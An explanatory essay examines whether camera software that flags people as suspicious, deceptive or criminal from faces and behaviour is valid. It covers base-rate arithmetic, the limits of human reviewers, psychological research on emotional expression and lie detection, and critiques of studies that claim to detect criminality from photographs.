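# Automated suspicion from faces and behaviour: whether it is valid, and whether human reviewers catch its errors

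## What the systems claim to detect and how a flag leads to action

Police forces, border agencies, shops and schools run camera footage through software that picks out people for attention. Some of that software compares a face with stored photographs to identify someone. Other products analyse expression, posture or movement and mark a person as nervous, aggressive, deceptive or likely to commit a crime. The software produces a flag, which marks a person as suspicious, deceptive or a possible match. A flag normally goes to a reviewer (often called the human in the loop), who decides whether to ignore it or to stop, search or accuse the person.

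Makers and users of these systems commonly say that the software detects something real and that a human makes the final decision. Each assurance needs its own evidence, because a valid detector could still do harm if people use it carelessly, and careful reviewers might in principle catch a poor detector's errors.

Police have used faces for centuries both to identify people and to read their state of mind, according to Urquhart and Miranda's *Policing faces* (2021), a study of British police and facial surveillance. In a polygraph, or lie detector, test, an examiner attaches sensors to the body and records heart rate, blood pressure and breathing during questioning. Cameras need no sensors on the body and no cooperation from the subject, so a method once limited to a suspect under questioning can now cover everyone who walks past.

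### Identity, emotion and guilt

Face recognition is used to identify people. The software turns the features of a face into a mathematical representation and compares it with those of known faces. If it finds a close enough match, it identifies the passer-by as a particular person on a list. A passport or a fingerprint can usually settle whether the identification is correct. The match doesn't show what the person is doing or feeling, so any grounds for suspicion are those the police already had when they put the name on the list.

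The output of an emotion recognition system is a claim about a person's inner state, such as anger or fear. The system does not need to know the person's name. No document could settle whether the claim is correct, because the best available evidence is the person's own account, which they may have reasons to withhold.

A claim about guilt or intent goes further and concerns what the person has done, is hiding or is about to do. HTX, the science and technology agency for Singapore's police and border services, makes such claims unusually frankly. In an article about its profiling team, it reported that the team believes one can tell a suspicious person from an innocent one just by looking. In another article, HTX (2024) described the aim as identifying potential offenders before they commit a crime or enter the country.

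The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) defined inferential technology as technology that analyses the body and its movements to infer information about the person. This includes systems that make claims about emotion, intent or action. The category is broad enough to cover both a person who has collapsed, which anyone watching the footage can see, and a person who is lying in a polygraph test, which nobody can see.

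The line between inference and identification is also not always clear. In his *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026), Jonathan Hall, the barrister who serves as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, pointed out that some inferences might one day single out an individual as a fingerprint does, while others would reveal a great deal about a person without distinguishing them from anyone else. Vendors can also combine the two functions, telling police who someone is and, supposedly, how they feel, and Urquhart and Miranda expected this to happen. The mood reading is the weaker inference, and a correct identification does not make it more reliable.

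### The steps from image to guilt

In *How AI uses micro-vibrations on the face to detect emotions* (Yang, 2023), HTX describes a trial in which engineers set up a high-resolution camera outside an event. Software mapped points on people's faces and necks, measured the minute movements of those points, converted the movements into frequencies and classified the frequencies as emotions. Security staff could then look for agitated or anxious people, on the theory that suspicious people tend to show these emotions before or after a crime.

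Measuring the movement is an engineering problem, and a hard one outdoors. The HTX team had to allow for camera distance, lighting and the motion of the crowd. A related HTX tool looks for micro-expressions, involuntary facial movements that last less than half a second. The software lays 468 landmarks over a face and tracks the distances between them (HTX, 2024). When someone frowns, for example, the inner ends of the eyebrows move closer together. The team then has to find landmarks that behave consistently on different faces. Measurement errors are at least easy to discover, because a person can check the recording to see whether the brow moved. This check provides ground truth, which is independent knowledge of whether the flagged person did, or was, what the flag says.

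Inferring emotion from muscle movement is less secure. Shaun Wee, an engineer on the project, maintained that a person who feels a given emotion will always show at least one of its associated muscle movements, however hard they try to hide it. Even if he is right, the software has to infer the emotion from the movement, which is reliable only if the movement is rare when the emotion is absent. Wee's own list includes a furrowed brow under both anger and sadness. People also frown in bright sunlight, which the engineers had at the outdoor trial.

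The next step, inferring guilt from emotion, can go wrong in both directions because innocent people can be nervous and guilty people can be calm. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an American review of the science behind lie detectors, lists truthful people who are very anxious about the test among those likely to produce false positives. Within the industry, the Emotional Intelligence Academy (2017), a training company, held that people with hostile intent will generally be stressed and show it, but warned against assuming that they always will, or that a nervous person must have hostile intent. Wee also conceded that the micro-expression tool cannot definitively establish whether someone is lying.

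Errors compound across the three inferences. If each inference were right 90% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right only about 73% of the time.

Video anomaly detection systems flag unusual behaviour without trying to infer anyone's inner state. Developers train a model on long stretches of footage from one place so that it learns what is usual there. A lone person who drifts towards the edge of a railway platform at noon may trigger an alert where a rush-hour crowd would not. The Institute of Current World Affairs' (ICWA's) *From keeping records to keeping watch* says that such a system detects only that a pattern of pixels is rare. Deciding whether a rare event is suspicious takes a further judgement, and most unusual behaviour is not criminal.

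### What one vendor claims

Emotivae, an American company founded in 2025, sells software that it says alerts security operators before an incident happens. According to its trade listing, dated August 2026, the software reads micro-expressions, blink rate, pupil size, posture, gesture and surroundings from live video, and recognises patterns that precede aggression, theft and self-harm. The company also claims to detect a mismatch between the expression a person shows and the emotion underneath, which it calls "the point where intent becomes visible". It claims an accuracy of over 90%, validated on public data sets of facial expressions, emotions and actions.

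These are a seller's statements, and the accuracy figure is not enough to support the rest of the listing. Data sets of this kind consist of recordings labelled with what the people in them express or do, so a high score is evidence that the software can reproduce those labels. It does not establish that strangers in a station who show a certain pattern go on to attack someone, and the company gives no figure in the listing for how often flagged people did.

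Emotivae grants that a single signal is noise but argues that several signals converging over time amount to a prediction. That would be a good argument if the signals went wrong for unrelated reasons. But fear may well make an innocent person blink more, have wide pupils and stand stiffly all at once, so that the signals converge on the wrong answer.

*Preventing It Before It Happens*, from the vendor MorphCast, analyses a recording in which an act of aggression occurs at the 29th second. Scores for anger, anxiety and worry were high or rising from the 20th second on, and the company concluded that one could have predicted the escalation a few seconds early. But the analysts knew how the recording ended. A buyer needs to know how often the same scores rise together when no aggression follows.

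### From the camera to the stop

The path from flag to action is best documented for British police use of live face recognition. Officers draw up a watchlist of wanted people and park a van with a camera in a busy street. The system compares each passing face with the list and deletes the data of anyone it does not match. A possible match alerts an officer, who compares the two images and decides whether they show the same person, as the government guide *Police use of facial recognition* explains. According to evidence published by the UK Parliament, the officer first judges whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to engage with the person, and then what action, if any, to take. British Transport Police (2026) promise in their policy that a human will always decide whether to engage.

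On the street, a flag can lead to action very quickly. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a deployment in Victoria, central London, where an alert reached the control van within an hour. Officers approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant, so his release did not mean the match was wrong, and someone who counted only arrests would have misread the case.

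Flags from inferential technology follow a less fixed procedure. Kee Ein Cern, who helps to lead profiling at HTX, described it in an article published by the security trade fair Milipol Asia-Pacific while the system was still in development. Behavioural indicators first narrow the crowd, and officers then narrow it again by asking the remaining people a few questions. In the interview room, HTX leaves it to investigators to decide whether someone is lying. HTX has since described a plan to extend screening beyond fixed checkpoints, using video analytics, behavioural signals and bio-sensing. In London, Hammersmith and Fulham council is spending £3 million to add AI to 500 cameras and plans to detect "aggressive" behaviour, according to documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

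An officer with a face recognition alert can compare a stored photograph with the person in front of them, then ask for a name and papers. Papers are independent information, meaning evidence about the flagged person that does not come from the flag or the cues behind it. By contrast, an officer who receives an alert for anxiety sees someone who looks anxious, which is the same cue that triggered the alert, and being stopped by the police may well make the person look more anxious. To learn anything new, the officer has to search the person, check records or ask questions whose answers can be verified, so an innocent person suffers some of the harm of a false alert before the check is complete.

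Some stops go far beyond a few questions. In October 2025 armed police surrounded Taki Allen, a teenager who was waiting for a ride outside his Baltimore high school after football practice, and ordered him to the ground at gunpoint. Surveillance software had flagged him as apparently holding a gun, but he had been eating Doritos. The case shows how forceful the response to a wrong flag can be. It is not evidence about emotion recognition, because the software was designed to detect objects and did not analyse his face.

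### How many flagged people are guilty

Even an accurate system can produce flags that are nearly all wrong. Whether it does depends on the base rate, the share of the screened people who really are offenders or liars, together with two properties of the system. Sensitivity is the share of real offenders or liars whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of innocent or truthful people whom it does not flag. What the reviewer needs to know is the hit rate among the flagged: the share of flagged people who are rightly flagged, which statisticians call positive predictive value. The four are related as follows:

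hit rate = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are offenders. A system with 80% sensitivity flags 8 of the 10. With 95% specificity, it also flags 5% of the 99,990 innocent people, or about 5,000. About 0.16% of the people flagged for review are therefore offenders, or one for every 625 innocent people.

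The street example is invented, but it resembles one used for lie detection. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002), the National Academies' announcement of its polygraph review, described a hypothetical agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with the test set to catch 80% of the spies. The base rate there is one in 1,000, ten times the rate in the street example.

Overall accuracy hides the problem, because the imagined street system classifies about 95% of people correctly, while a system that never flagged anyone would score 99.99%. Emotivae advertises adjustable thresholds that let customers control false positives. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but generally misses more offenders. For half of its flags to be right at 80% sensitivity, the street system could flag only 8 of the 99,990 innocent people.

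Now add a reviewer. The table gives average results for two of them.

| | Offenders still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 8 | about 5,000 | 0.16% |
| Reviewer dismisses a random tenth of the flags | 7.2 | about 4,500 | 0.16% |
| Reviewer clears 90% of the innocent and 10% of the offenders | 7.2 | about 500 | 1.4% |

The reviewer who dismisses a tenth of flags at random spares some 500 innocent people but also loses a tenth of the flagged offenders, so the remaining flags are no more likely to be right than before. The discerning reviewer, who keeps 90% of flagged offenders but only 10% of flagged innocent people, improves the hit rate about ninefold. Before review, the odds that a flagged person is an offender are about 1 to 625. Review multiplies those odds by the share of flagged offenders kept divided by the share of flagged innocent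 people kept, which is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 for the random reviewer and 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 for the discerning one.

Review therefore helps only as far as the reviewer can tell offenders from innocent people. The number of flags a reviewer rejects doesn't measure this ability, since the random reviewer also rejects hundreds. The discerning reviewer, who is right about nine people in ten, still sends about 70 innocent people on to a stop or search for each offender. Nine in ten is a generous assumption when the officer can judge only by demeanour, because people who judge lies that way do little better than chance.

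Reviewers may also fail to use the judgement they have. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, which can mean acting on a wrong flag or missing something the system did not flag. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it agrees with one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. The safeguard against both is the override, a reviewer's decision to reject the system's output. Officers' opinions of the technology are a poor guide to how often they will override it. Urquhart and Miranda cite researchers who observed the London police trials of face recognition and found great faith in the systems, even among people who knew of their possible limitations, yet most of the 26 frontline officers interviewed for *Policing faces* in 2018 and 2019 were sceptical. Neither finding shows what officers do when an alert is wrong.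 To learn that, researchers have to observe officers' decisions and know whether each alert was correct.

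## Psychological studies of whether faces reveal emotion, lying or guilt

Software that labels a passer-by as angry or afraid depends on the theory that each emotion has its own facial expression, which an observer can recognise. The theory's best-known defender is the American psychologist Paul Ekman. In his basic-emotion view, people evolved a small set of emotions, each with its own bodily changes, function and facial expression. According to van Heijst and colleagues (2023), theorists agree on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. Most experiments add surprise.

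On this view, an angry person typically draws the brows together, widens the eyes and tightens the lips. Ekman and his followers hold that expressions vary around a typical pattern, and that people also suppress or alter their expressions to suit the company, following what psychologists call display rules. But they think the pattern remains distinct enough for an observer to tell which emotion is present.

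### Evidence from posed faces

Much of the early evidence came from experiments in which people chose words for emotions from a list to match photographs of posed faces. Western participants pick the expected word about 85% of the time, according to Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University and a leading critic of Ekman's view. Much of this agreement depends on the list. When Americans can use any word they like, they name the expected emotion less than half the time. A participant with a list can work by elimination, and someone who would have called a face "worried" or "disgruntled" has to choose fear or anger.

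Ekman also tested the theory on people who had little contact with the West. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, describes a study in which Ekman read short stories to Fore people in Papua New Guinea and asked each of them to show how his face would look if he were the person in the story. American students then watched recordings of nine of the Fore and chose among six emotion words. They picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Guessing would score about 17%, so the students did little better than chance at recognising fear, an emotion that interests security staff.

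Studies of posed expressions also don't test what surveillance requires, because a person asked to look angry shows what he thinks an angry face looks like. People may widely share that idea without making the face when they are angry. Barrett and colleagues compared poses from two cross-cultural experiments with facial movements that other researchers had recorded during emotional episodes. The poses were closer to the textbook expressions, in some cases much closer.

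### How often people scowl when they are angry

Barrett told The Verge that she and her four co-authors spent two years on the review, which covered more than 1,000 studies, and were not sure at the outset that they would agree. Two of the co-authors, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, had published experiments that took the textbook expressions for granted.

Even if angry people scowl, a scowling person may not be angry. Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for inferring an emotion from an expression, which psychologists call a reverse inference. The expression must be reliable, meaning that people usually make it when they have the emotion (this is what sensitivity measures in a detector). It must be specific, meaning that people rarely make it otherwise. The pattern must hold across people, situations and cultures. The inference must also be valid, meaning that there is good reason to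 think the person really is in that emotional state.

To assess reliability, the review used a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. Researchers showed people films or pictures, or put them in situations, that were likely to arouse an emotion, and recorded their facial movements. The predicted expression appeared in 19% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 15% to 25% across emotions. Where researchers measured intensity, the correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Reliability was better than chance for most of the emotions, but Barrett and colleagues class it as weak.

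Barrett has given several figures for how often people scowl when angry. She put it at about 25% of the time in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, and at less than 30% in The Verge. A magazine article, *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions*, gives about 35%, but it counts people who make only some of the movements of a scowl, which explains at least part of the difference. On any of these figures, most angry people are not scowling, and a detector that looks for scowls will miss them.

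Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, showed that the estimated link between emotion and expression depends on which expressions and coding methods are counted. They first included only studies that looked for the full expression using the Facial Action Coding System, in which trained coders record each visible muscle movement without interpreting it. The average co-occurrence of emotion and expression was 0.13. It rose to 0.23 when they included partial expressions and other coding methods. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. The same two psychologists had produced the pooled estimate that Barrett and colleagues used, so the later paper refines that estimate but does not independently confirm it.

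Specificity matters just as much to anyone who has to act on a flag, but much less is known about it. Most studies never reported how often people made the expression without having the emotion. Barrett gives the examples of people who scowl because they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. The best-studied case is the Duchenne smile, which lifts the mouth and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. Many psychologists took it for a sign of genuine happiness, but people can produce it at will. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in the first and 25 of 119 in the second. Whether a winner was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy he said he was.

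An example shows why the missing figure matters. Barrett estimates that people scowl in 25% of angry moments. For illustration, assume that they scowl in 5% of other moments and that one person in 20 in a queue is angry. Among 1,000 people, about 12 of the 50 who are angry would scowl, and so would about 48 of the 950 who are not. Only one scowling person in five would be angry, even though angry people are five times as likely to scowl as the others. If people scowl in 10% of other moments, because the sun is in their eyes or the queue is slow, the proportion falls to about one in nine.

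The third condition, generality, is largely untested in small, remote societies, where the test would be strictest. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured how people in these societies move their faces during real emotional events. Studies of how they interpret faces give some reason to doubt generality. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw anger and threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western textbooks label as fear. A screening system that applied the textbook label to them could therefore confuse anger with fear.

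Validity is the hardest condition to meet because nobody has an independent way to measure anger. Blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same in an angry person, and it also rises in other emotions. Researchers therefore rely on what participants say they feel, or on their own opinion of what emotion a situation should cause. In one influential experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away and recorded scowls, which they assumed showed anger. One of the researchers, Joseph Campos, later concluded with other colleagues that such movements show distress more generally.

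### What the defenders of facial expression reply

Barrett's position isn't the consensus of her field. In 2014 Ekman surveyed 248 scientists who had published on emotion. Of the 149 who answered, 119 said there was compelling evidence for universal signals of emotion in the face or voice. Barrett and colleagues, who report the survey, point out that it contained no questions about how much expressions vary. A scientist could consistently believe both that scowling is a universal sign of anger and that most angry people don't scowl.

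Some of the disagreement is about how large an effect has to be. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the numbers that Durán and Fernández-Dols had published. According to their comment, the association between emotion and expression is up to one and a half times the size of the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in personality and social psychology. This is a fair objection to the claim that faces carry no information about emotion. But most effects in social psychology are small, and researchers do not use them to decide whom to search. A correlation of 0.30 means that differences in the strength of the emotion account for about 9% of the differences in the strength of the expression. A correlation of that size can support a theory of emotion,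 but it is far too low for a judgement about one person.

Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner made a more ambitious reply in *Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal as Barrett's review. They agree that six emotions and six fixed faces are a poor description of emotional life, but conclude that psychologists have been testing too crude a theory. They argue that people distinguish dozens of emotions, including awe, embarrassment and triumph, and express them in blends of face, posture and voice. If so, the failure of the six textbook faces is weak evidence about how much a richer analysis could recover.

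Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) tried to supply that analysis in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. Almost 1,400 people, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan, watched short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes, and said which of 34 emotions they felt. Their webcams recorded 45,231 reactions to 2,185 videos. Human raters and a neural network then described the expressions, and a statistical model used those descriptions to predict how each video had made people feel. The researchers found 21 distinct dimensions of emotional experience and could predict at least 12 of them from faces. The facial movements involved were similar across cultures, although their intensity often differed in Japan.

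The predictions were good when the researchers averaged the faces of everyone who had watched the same video, correlating with the average reported feeling at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate. A single reaction captured 14.5% of the variance in the average expression among Americans and 3.1% among Japanese. Averaging cancels out individual habits, so the average face is mainly informative about the video. A film studio could use that to test whether a joke works, but a border officer sees one traveller's reaction and cannot average it with those of other people in the same situation.

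The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively and to react so that others would understand their feelings. They added this instruction after people in pilot runs said they had been holding back. People with something to hide will do the reverse, as will many others who just dislike being watched. The paper's affiliations include Hume AI, a company whose business is measuring emotional expression, which is a reason to want independent replication. The data set is, however, far larger than any before it.

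Another study in the same tradition, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, found that 21 of 28 kinds of expression had closely similar meanings across cultures. This supports Cowen's claim that people share a rich vocabulary of facial expressions. But the study concerns the meaning people attach to an expression, and they can agree on that meaning even when the person making the expression is insincere.

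If the richer theory is right, facial movement is systematically related to feeling after all, and researchers have a better way to study the relation. The theory might eventually justify some readings of individuals, if the analysis also includes voice, posture and circumstances. It does not support inferring guilt from feeling, because none of the participants had committed a crime or was planning one.

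Most of the information about a person's emotion may come from the circumstances rather than the face. Barrett and colleagues tested this in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, using 604 photographs of professional actors. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI* describes the procedure. A photographer gave each actor a detailed scene to play, such as a biker who comes out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. One group of volunteers then rated the emotion in the written scenes alone, a second rated the faces alone, and a third rated each face together with its scene. The third group's ratings depended more on the scene than on the face, and actors playing the same emotion moved their faces in many different ways.

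Actors perform for an audience, so the experiment cannot establish what people do when they really feel an emotion, but it is relevant to what an observer can learn from a cropped image. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett makes the same point with a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams, whose expression reads differently once the viewer learns that she has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open. An officer on the spot may be able to see that a scowling man has missed his train, but an alert containing only his face and the word "anger" omits that context.

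### Micro-expressions

Defenders of the basic-emotion view can explain much of the variation by saying that people hide what they feel. That explanation does not help surveillance, because the camera films the face that people choose to show. This is why micro-expressions are appealing. They are split-second facial movements that, according to Ekman, reveal an emotion before the person can suppress it. HTX, whose detector tracks them, says they are hard to control because they are tied to the brain's limbic system, a set of structures involved in emotion. It adds that investigators can easily miss them in an interview, and that its tool, unlike a polygraph, needs no trained operator.

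The method can work only if people who conceal an emotion regularly produce micro-expressions. For *Reading Between the Lies* (2008), Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke showed volunteers emotional pictures, asked them to respond with a genuine, faked or suppressed expression, and examined the recordings frame by frame. Micro-expressions were rare, and most participants produced none. Those that did occur involved only the upper or lower half of the face. This contradicts the HTX engineer's belief that a tell-tale movement will always appear. Even a perfect detector of micro-expressions would find nothing in most people who are hiding an emotion.

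Ekman also developed a course that teaches people to spot these movements. Jordan and colleagues, in *A Test of the Micro-Expressions Training Tool* (2019), gave it to one group, gave a second group a sham course and left a third untrained, then asked all three to tell liars from truth-tellers on video. The trained group did no better than the others. Software may detect the movements faster than a trained person, but speed doesn't help it identify what caused them.

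### The cues that liars give

Lying could in principle change people's behaviour directly, without an emotion causing the change. People all over the world believe that liars look away, shift in their seats, touch their faces and seem nervous. Police officers, teachers and social workers share these beliefs, according to *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, a recent study of beliefs about signs of lying.

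The same study summarises the standard test of such beliefs, a 2003 analysis in which Bella DePaulo and colleagues pooled 120 studies comparing liars with truth-tellers on 158 cues. Nearly three quarters of the cues had no relation to lying, and most of the others had only a weak one. Still, about 40 cues were related to lying, when only about eight would be expected to pass a conventional significance test by chance, so liars probably do differ from truth-tellers in some respects. The differences are too small for an observer to rely on in a single conversation. Averted eyes are also unlikely to be a good cue, because liars have heard of it and can deliberately hold the other person's gaze.

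What people say is more useful for detecting lies than how they look while saying it. Liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more, and studies have found moderate effects for such cues. Investigators can get better evidence by asking for details they can check. A camera above a concourse does not record statements, so any system that relies on it has only the weaker visual cues.

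### How well people detect lies

People are poor at catching liars, as such weak cues would suggest. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled experiments in which people judged, without special equipment, whether somebody was lying. On average they were right 54% of the time. In the usual design half of the statements are lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Professionals such as police officers did no better than other people. *A Survey on the Criteria Used to Judge (Fake) News* (2025) still cites the 54% estimate as the field's prominent and recurrent finding.

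One reason for the low score is truth bias, the tendency to assume that other people are honest. This assumption is sensible in ordinary life because most statements are true, so someone who believes everything will be right more often there than in the laboratory. An officer who sees that a machine has flagged someone as suspicious may no longer assume that the person is honest. Experiments without machine advice cannot show how much a flag affects the officer's judgement.

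These studies do indicate how little a reviewer can add by judging demeanour himself. In the invented street example, the system flagged 8 offenders and about 5,000 innocent people. If a reviewer interviewed them all and judged 54% of each group correctly, he would still suspect about 4 of the offenders and 2,300 of the innocent people. He would have let about half of the offenders go, and the number of innocent people for each offender would have fallen only from 625 to just over 500.

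Critics of this research object that students telling trivial lies in a laboratory have no reason to be nervous, whereas a smuggler facing prison does. Liars may well show more strain when the stakes are high, but high stakes also frighten innocent people. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, whether or not they are lying.

### Why innocent people look guilty

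Suppose a customs officer asks two travellers whether they packed their own bags. One is carrying drugs and fears discovery. The other is carrying nothing, but officials have disbelieved her before and she is worried about missing her connection. Fear gives both of them dry mouths and stiff faces and makes them think about where to look, but these signs don't show what they are afraid of. Ekman himself warned against treating signs of fear as proof of guilt. He called this the Othello error, after Shakespeare's jealous husband, who takes his wife's terror at being accused as proof that she betrayed him. Being stopped can also make a person more anxious, so the officer's suspicion may help produce the signs that seem to confirm it.

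Polygraph tests produce false positives among anxious truthful people for the same reason. *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements*, a study of gaze and blinking during questioning, used an alternative, the concealed information test, which looks for recognition instead of fear. The examiner shows a series of items, such as possible murder weapons, and checks whether the suspect reacts differently to the one actually used. An innocent person who is terrified should be about equally terrified by all of them. Automated lie detectors that look for general signs of stress lack this protection. The examiner must know details of the crime that only the culprit would recognise, so the concealed information test cannot be used on a crowd in which no crime has yet occurred.

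Barrett and colleagues report that judges and jurors routinely use a defendant's facial movements to assess guilt and remorse. Defendants whose faces seem untrustworthy receive harsher sentences than they otherwise would. A face is more likely to seem untrustworthy if its natural structure resembles a scowl, even when the defendant makes no facial movement.

People who consistently depart from the expected demeanour are misjudged systematically, not at random. Many autistic people, for example, avoid eye contact or fidget, which most people expect of a liar. *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility* (Lim, Young and Brewer, 2021) tested whether this affects how others judge them. In the study, 1,410 non-autistic people watched filmed interviews with 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults and rated how truthful and credible the speakers seemed. They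 judged the autistic adults to be more deceptive than the non-autistic adults, although the autistic adults were telling the truth.

*The Brunswik Lens Model*, a later paper on deception and autism, describes the experiment and sets it in a framework that helps to explain the result. Observers cannot see honesty directly, so they infer it from cues, as though through a lens, and they make mistakes when they rely on cues that are unrelated to honesty. They misread averted eyes in everyone, but most people look away only occasionally, so the mistakes are scattered. A person who habitually looks away is misjudged in the same way at every checkpoint and in every interview, and an officer who reviews a flag for averted eyes will not correct it if he also believes that they are a sign of lying.

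## Tests of software that judges criminality from photographs

Some researchers have used software to look for criminality in the structure of the face, analysing only a still photograph. Facial structure is more permanent than expressions and gestures, which change with feelings and circumstances.

The idea goes back to Cesare Lombroso, a 19th-century Italian doctor who studied the anatomy of hundreds of criminals. He believed that criminals were born criminals, throwbacks to a more primitive stage of evolution, and that they could be identified by their jaws, foreheads, eyes and ears. According to *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from the Calling Bullshit course on misleading uses of data, scientists debunked his theories in the first half of the 20th century. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, attribute his downfall to a lack of valid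 control groups. Without measuring comparable people who had committed no crime, he could not tell which features, if any, set criminals apart.

### The experiment on Chinese identity photographs

Software makes the comparison easy to run, but the result still depends on the choice of control group. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) presents a much-discussed study of this kind and replies to its critics. The two engineers collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars. They took 1,126 from the web; these showed men they classed as non-criminals, including waiters, taxi drivers, lawyers and professors. The other 730 showed men they classed as criminals. Chinese police authorities had published 330 of these as pictures of wanted suspects, and one city's police department supplied the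 other 400 under a confidentiality agreement. Wu and Zhang divide the 730 into 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders, but those figures add up to 771.

Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, converted it to greyscale and evened out the tones. They then trained four classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new ones. Logistic regression combines measurements of the face into a probability. The k-nearest-neighbours method gives a face the most common label among the faces most similar to it. A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates the two groups, and a convolutional neural network learns its own features from the pixels. The researchers repeatedly trained each program on nine tenths of the photographs and tested it on the other tenth. The neural network was the most accurate, classifying 89.51%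 correctly. A program that labelled every man a non-criminal would have scored about 61%, the share of non-criminals in the collection.

Wu and Zhang also assigned the labels at random and trained the programs again. Accuracy fell to 48%, so the programs had not just memorised quirks of a small sample. But shuffling the labels also breaks any link between the labels and the source of the photographs, so this check could not show whether the programs had been sorting pictures by source. To mask traces of particular cameras, Wu and Zhang added visible noise to the images, and the neural network's accuracy dropped to about 77%. They took the remaining accuracy as evidence that the faces of criminals and non-criminals differ, but the network could still have been relying on expressions such as smiles, which noise does not hide.

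In another check, Wu and Zhang took four casual photographs of each of ten male students in different surroundings, and the programs' verdicts were consistent a little over 83% of the time. They counted this as a success, but a different photograph of the same man sometimes changed the verdict.

### Smiles, collars and cameras

Wu and Zhang's software may have been detecting who was smiling. The men they classed as criminals had more sharply curved upper lips and a narrower angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Both differences were around 20%. According to *Calling Bullshit*, a smile straightens the upper lip and pulls the corners of the mouth apart. People are more likely to be smiling in the flattering pictures they choose for professional websites than in the ones police choose for wanted notices.

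Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiles. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smile in the averaged faces of non-criminals, only a more relaxed look, and Wu and Zhang suggested that Western critics were reading the faces differently. They may be right, but a relaxed look is also an expression, not a fixed feature of the face. Wu and Zhang admitted that they had not controlled for such faint differences.

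Critics also pointed to the white collars that some men wore in the sample pictures. The engineers answered that the software had used only cropped faces, which excluded the collars. But the objection led them to concede that they had no information about the men's social class, and that they expected accuracy to fall if they could control for it. About half of the non-criminals had university degrees.

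They rejected any practical use of their method and calculated that, even with the accuracy they reported, a man it flagged would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. They felt that the press had ignored this. The calculation is sound, but it assumes that the program was detecting criminality.

Bowyer and colleagues tested that assumption on a later, even more striking result. *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect*, by Hashemi and Hall, had reported 97% accuracy in distinguishing 5,000 police mugshots in an American government collection from 5,000 faces in five research collections. The mugshots were all prints digitised with one model of camera, whereas the other pictures came straight from various cameras. The two sets also used different file formats. Hashemi and Hall knew that the conditions differed but thought the effect on their result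 was probably slight.

The two sets of faces also differed in their share of men, who appeared in about 96% of the mugshots and 75% of the comparison pictures. Calling every man a criminal and every woman innocent would have been right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 mugshots from the same government collection and 1,721 pictures from a public set of faces found on the web. They trained a simple program on the directions of edges in the images, and it told the two sets apart with 95.86% accuracy. They then gave it 689 photographs from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction. The program labelled 63% of those people criminals.

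The first result shows that a crude program can come close to the published accuracy without detecting anything about criminality. The second shows how such a program fails on pictures from a new source. Neither result proves that Hashemi and Hall's network made no use of facial structure, but their study design could not show that it did. The journal has since retracted their paper. Newer, more powerful networks would not solve the problem, because they are better at finding any consistent difference between two sets of pictures.

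Wu and Zhang drew encouragement from the work of Alexander Todorov, a psychologist who found that people largely agree about which strangers look trustworthy or dominant. Bowyer and colleagues point out that such agreement is not evidence that these first impressions are true, and Todorov himself has attacked the revival of physiognomy, the practice of reading character from faces. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov place software that predicts criminality in that tradition and explain why they consider the models deeply flawed.

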